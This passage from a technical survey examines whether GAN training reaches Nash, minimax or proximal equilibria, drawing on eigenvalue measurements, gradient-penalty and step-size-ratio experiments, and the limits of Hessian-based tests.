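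The equilibrium in which the generator exactly matches the data is of limited use in practice. The data is a finite training set, so a generator that matches it exactly has memorised it. Common restrictions on the generator's weights also prevent an exact match.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a generator that falls short. The data is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²I, where σ > 1. The generator is G(z) = Wz + u with standard Gaussian noise z, and W may not stretch any vector by more than a factor of 1, so the generated samples are always less spread out than the data. Under these assumptions:

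- The original GAN has no Nash equilibrium if the noise and the data have the same dimension and the discriminator is unrestricted. The same holds for a broad family of related objectives.
- The second-order Wasserstein GAN has no Nash equilibrium, and no local one either if the discriminator is a quadratic function.
- The first-order Wasserstein GAN has no Nash equilibrium in one dimension.

Intuitively, the best discriminator gives high scores far from the centre because real samples are more common there relative to generated ones. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator can lower the payoff by shifting its mean u away from the centre. The payoff is concave in at least one direction of u, so it has no local minimum in u.

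One can check this by hand for the second-order Wasserstein GAN in one dimension with σ = 2. Let the generator have mean u and standard deviation w ≤ 1, and let the discriminator be D(s) = ½ps² + qs with p < 1. The payoff works out as

f = 2p − (w² + (u + q)²)/(2(1 − p)) + ½(w² + u²),

and maximising over p and q gives φ = ½(2 − w)² + ½u². The best generator therefore has w = 1 and u = 0, and the discriminator answers with p = ½ and q = 0. If the discriminator stays there, the payoff is ½ − ½u², so the generator gains by moving its mean in either direction.

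The point is still a good solution for a generator that moves first. In u and q, the payoff near it is ½ − ½u² − 2uq − q², so A = −1, B = −2 and C = −2. Because C is negative and the Schur complement is 1, the point is a strict local minimax point. GDA is stable there for every ratio γ above ½.

For general σ the same calculation gives A = 1 − σ, which is positive if the data is less spread out than the generator's samples (σ < 1). This agrees with a remark by Farnia and Ozdaglar that the best Wasserstein generator gives a Nash equilibrium when σ < 1 and W is not allowed to shrink any vector. So a mismatch destroys the equilibrium only in some cases.

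### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard GANs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrity faces) for 200,000 generator updates. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000 updates.

In all six experiments the generator's objective fell rapidly from the start, and the images lost their quality completely. This is good evidence that training did not end at local Nash equilibria. But the objective would also fall if training had not reached a stationary point, and freezing the discriminator does not distinguish this case from a stationary point that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

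### Proximal equilibria

As an alternative, Farnia and Ozdaglar let the discriminator respond but charge it for moving. They replace the payoff by

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [ V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖² ]

and call a Nash equilibrium of this new game a λ-proximal equilibrium. At λ = 0 the response is free, and the proximal equilibria are the global minimax points. As λ grows, the response becomes more expensive and the set shrinks towards the Nash equilibria. Every proximal equilibrium is therefore a global minimax point.

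They measure the distance between two discriminators by the average squared difference of their slopes over the real data. In the example with σ = 2, shifting q then costs ½λq². After the discriminator's best shift, the payoff is

½ + (2/(2 + λ) − ½)u²,

so the best generator gives a proximal equilibrium for λ ≤ 2. Their Theorem 2 guarantees this for λ = 1 in the second-order Wasserstein GAN, provided that the set of optimal discriminators is convex.

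Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing experiment with the proximal payoff at λ = 0.1. The objective and the images changed little in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the objective fell about a third as much as in the original experiment.

They also trained GANs directly on the proximal payoff. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised the Inception score for all four networks they tried, in one case from 5.62 to 6.12. The score is higher when a standard image classifier recognises the generated images confidently and finds many different classes among them. But proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator update, compared with 5 in ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

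### Curvature and rotation in trained networks

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the second derivatives directly. They trained two kinds of GAN, one with the non-saturating cost and one Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, on a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the weights that had performed best during training, they took four measurements:

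1. **Gradient norm.** A small value suggests a nearby stationary point.
2. **Path-angle.** This is the cosine of the angle between the two players' combined gradient and the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. Near a point that only attracts, it switches sign. Rotation produces a bump.
3. **Eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian.** These test for stability and rotation.
4. **Eigenvalues of each player's own Hessian.** These test for a local Nash equilibrium. Berard and colleagues computed the 20 eigenvalues of largest absolute value on the image datasets and 100 on the Gaussians.

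The path-angle showed a bump in every case, and the Jacobians had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. These results extend those of *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), which found that most eigenvalues near the equilibrium lay very close to the imaginary axis on a mixture of eight Gaussians. Rotation therefore also occurs outside toy games such as xy.

Most of the points appeared to be stable. The main exception was the Wasserstein GAN on the Gaussians, which had some eigenvalues on the unstable side but performed about as well as the stable networks.

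The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss in every case, so none of the points was a local Nash equilibrium. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle-shaped surface because the surface rotates fast enough. In a GAN, the discriminator's response removes what the generator would gain by moving away from the saddle point. Berard and colleagues question whether GAN training needs a Nash equilibrium, since the networks produced good images without one.

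At a local minimax point, or a Stackelberg equilibrium if the game is not zero-sum, the generator's loss can have negative curvature but the discriminator's cannot. Berard and colleagues found negative curvature for both players in the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10. That GAN may therefore have been near the least desirable kind of point, which is stable but not a local solution of the game in which the generator moves first.

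Other measurements from the period gave broadly similar results. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020) computed the full range of Hessian eigenvalues and found the discriminator at a local minimum of its loss and the generator at a saddle point. Fiez and colleagues also estimated eigenvalues of the Schur complement. In one small GAN, the eigenvalues after 60,000 updates suggested that ordinary gradient training had reached a Nash equilibrium. In another, it had reached a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not Nash, and the generator still performed well.

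### A good generator at an unstable point

*On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) shows how a good generator can arise at a point that is not an equilibrium for either order of play. In these games, the data is Gaussian noise passed through an unknown filter, which the generator has to learn. The payoff is the squared difference between the average features of n real samples and n generated ones. The generator can represent the true filter, but the two finite samples never match exactly.

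The outcome depends on which features the discriminator can use:

- **One direction.** If the discriminator picks a single direction and compares variances along it, there is almost surely no Nash equilibrium. The generator can always match the variance in the chosen direction, which brings the payoff to zero, but some other direction then has a mismatch.
- **As many complex directions as the data has coordinates.** There is a stationary point where the discriminator uses the Fourier frequencies and the generator matches the data's strength at each frequency. The generator approaches the true distribution as n grows, but the point is not a Nash equilibrium.
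- **Features unaffected by shifts in time.** Every generator that matches the data's frequencies forms a Nash equilibrium with any discriminator.

In the second game the payoff is a sum of squares that equals zero at the stationary point, so the discriminator's choice there is its worst. The point is therefore not a local minimax point either. But the discriminator's unwanted curvature shrinks to zero as n grows, so the point becomes hard to distinguish from an equilibrium.

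Zhang simulated GDA with four data coordinates and equal step sizes, starting very close to this point. With n = 100, most runs moved away. With n = 10,000, the runs stayed near the good generators for 10,000 updates, but after a million updates the payoff was slowly rising in most of them. In a more accurate simulation of continuous-time GDA, the generator's error stayed constant in most runs even when the payoff rose, so the drift was mainly in the discriminator. This may partly explain why GANs can work well without reaching an equilibrium, although Zhang treats the question as open for practical networks.

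### Step-size ratios and gradient penalties

Fiez and Ratliff tested whether a faster discriminator helps in practice. Their networks also used a gradient penalty, which subtracts

(μ/2)·E‖∂D/∂s‖²

from the discriminator's payoff, where the average is over real samples s. It discourages the discriminator from changing steeply around real data.

In the Dirac-GAN, all the real data is at 0, the generator produces a single point x, and the discriminator is the line D(s) = ys. Near the origin the payoff is ½xy plus a constant, so GDA fails to converge, as it does on xy. The penalty adds −(μ/2)y², which gives A = 0, B = −μ and C = ½. Since B is negative and the Schur complement, 1/(4μ), is positive, the origin becomes a strict local minimax point. It is also stable at every ratio.

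In continuous time, the distance to the origin shrinks at a rate given by the smaller real part of

½(γμ ± √(γ²μ² − γ)).

For μ = 0.3 this rate is 0.15 at γ = 1, 1.2 at γ = 8 and about 1.07 at γ = 16. For μ = 1 it is 0.5 at γ = 1 and falls as γ rises. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the ratio at which convergence is fastest, but also lowers the best rate.

More generally, Fiez and Ratliff prove stability at every ratio for GANs with this penalty, if the generator matches the data exactly and some regularity conditions hold. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), which develops a modern baseline GAN, also assumes an exact match and uses the same kind of eigenvalue argument for local convergence.

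Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA at 32 × 32 pixels with the non-saturating cost. They fixed the generator's initial step size at 0.0001 and set the discriminator's to 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that. They ran each setting three times and evaluated a running average of the generator's weights.

They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes real and generated images through a standard image classifier, fits a Gaussian to the internal features of each set, and calculates

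‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

from the two means and covariances. Lower is better. The table gives mean scores with the slowest-moving average.

| Dataset and penalty | Updates | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 10 | 150,000 | 26.29 | 22.36 | 21.62 | 22.52 |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 1 | 150,000 | 24.6 | 21.05 | 19.49 | 20.27 |
| CIFAR-10, μ = 1 | 300,000 | 22.4 | 18.5 | 17.72 | 18.45 |
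| CelebA, μ = 10 | 150,000 | 7.07 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.43 |
| CelebA, μ = 1 | 150,000 | 7.01 | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.7 |
| CelebA, μ = 1 | 300,000 | 5.72 | 5.0 | 4.95 | 5.21 |

A ratio of 4 gave the best score in every row, but most of the gain came from moving from 1 to 2. The weaker penalty did better at every ratio. On CelebA, a ratio of 8 was clearly worse than 4 with the stronger penalty, but the two were close at 150,000 updates with the weaker one. This resembles the Dirac-GAN, where the ratio can't be as large when the penalty is stronger.

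On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights helped most when the learning-rate ratio was 1. Fiez and Ratliff take this as a sign that a larger ratio also damps the rotation in the training dynamics.

These scores do not test the threshold theorems, because the theorems apply to plain GDA and the experiments used RMSprop, which rescales the step for each weight. Fiez and Ratliff also did not measure whether the unaveraged weights were near a strict local minimax point. Because the generator's step was fixed, a larger ratio also meant a larger discriminator step, so the gain may come partly from the discriminator learning faster. The finding is still useful in practice, because trying a ratio of 2 or 4 adds no computation per update.

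### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies use measures that take less computation than Hessian eigenvalues. *UCD* (2025) considers GANs that generate images for a given label. Near the ideal Nash equilibrium, where the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be able to classify real images by how well they fit each label. In a leading GAN framework, the correct label was among the discriminator's top three in only 10% of cases and among its top ten in 20%. This suggests that the network was far from the ideal equilibrium, but it does not rule out a local Nash equilibrium with an imperfect generator.

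*Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) trained Wasserstein GANs on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of momentum. Runs that passed through regions with smaller average gradients also had lower FID. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2025) corrects for rotation with an easily computed estimate of the mixed derivatives. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), this improved FID by up to 30% over the common optimiser Adam. The result supports the view that rotation slows GAN training, although these datasets are simple.

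Theoretical work now also studies models closer to high-dimensional GANs. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) studies a model whose Jacobian splits into 2 × 2 blocks, so the stability test from the two-variable family applies to each block. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) attributes persistent oscillation to the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian and adds a feedback term to the gradients to damp it.

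### What an eigenvalue test can establish

An eigenvalue test is best at ruling out a local Nash equilibrium, because one clearly negative eigenvalue in the Hessian of either player's loss, taken over that player's own parameters, is enough. The test applies at a stationary point, but training with noisy gradients usually stops only near one. If the nearest stationary point is at distance r and the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, each eigenvalue changes by at most ρr, so a negative eigenvalue larger than ρr in size is still negative at the stationary point. For neural networks, ρ and r are usually unknown, so a small gradient norm makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the nearby stationary point is not a local Nash equilibrium.

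Small negative eigenvalues are weak evidence because they also appear in training without an opponent. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports them in language model training, which minimises a single loss, and notes earlier findings that they are much smaller than the largest positive ones. Berard and colleagues' result is stronger because their negative eigenvalues were among the 20 largest in absolute value.

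Confirming a local Nash equilibrium is much harder. The largest eigenvalues can all be positive while a smaller one is negative, and the zero eigenvalues from redundant weights make the test inconclusive.

A local minimax point is even harder to confirm, because computing the Schur complement involves dividing by the discriminator's curvature. If that curvature is −0.001 in some direction and the coupling to the generator is 0.1, that direction adds 0.1²/0.001 = 10 to the Schur complement. An error of +0.002 would make the curvature positive, and the point would fail the test for the discriminator.

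Stability also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can change whether a point is stable but cannot change the signs of the eigenvalues of A, B or the Schur complement. So the Jacobian of plain GDA does not determine where Adam converges. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) also found that the Jacobian's eigenvalues grew and spread out in angle during GAN training, so eigenvalues measured at one moment may not be representative of the rest of the run.

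Finally, a run can look stable for a long time near an unstable point. With a step size of 0.001, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 takes about 100,000 updates to grow by a factor of e. Zhang's runs with n = 10,000 behaved this way, and an eigenvalue that small is hard to detect in the noise of a real network.
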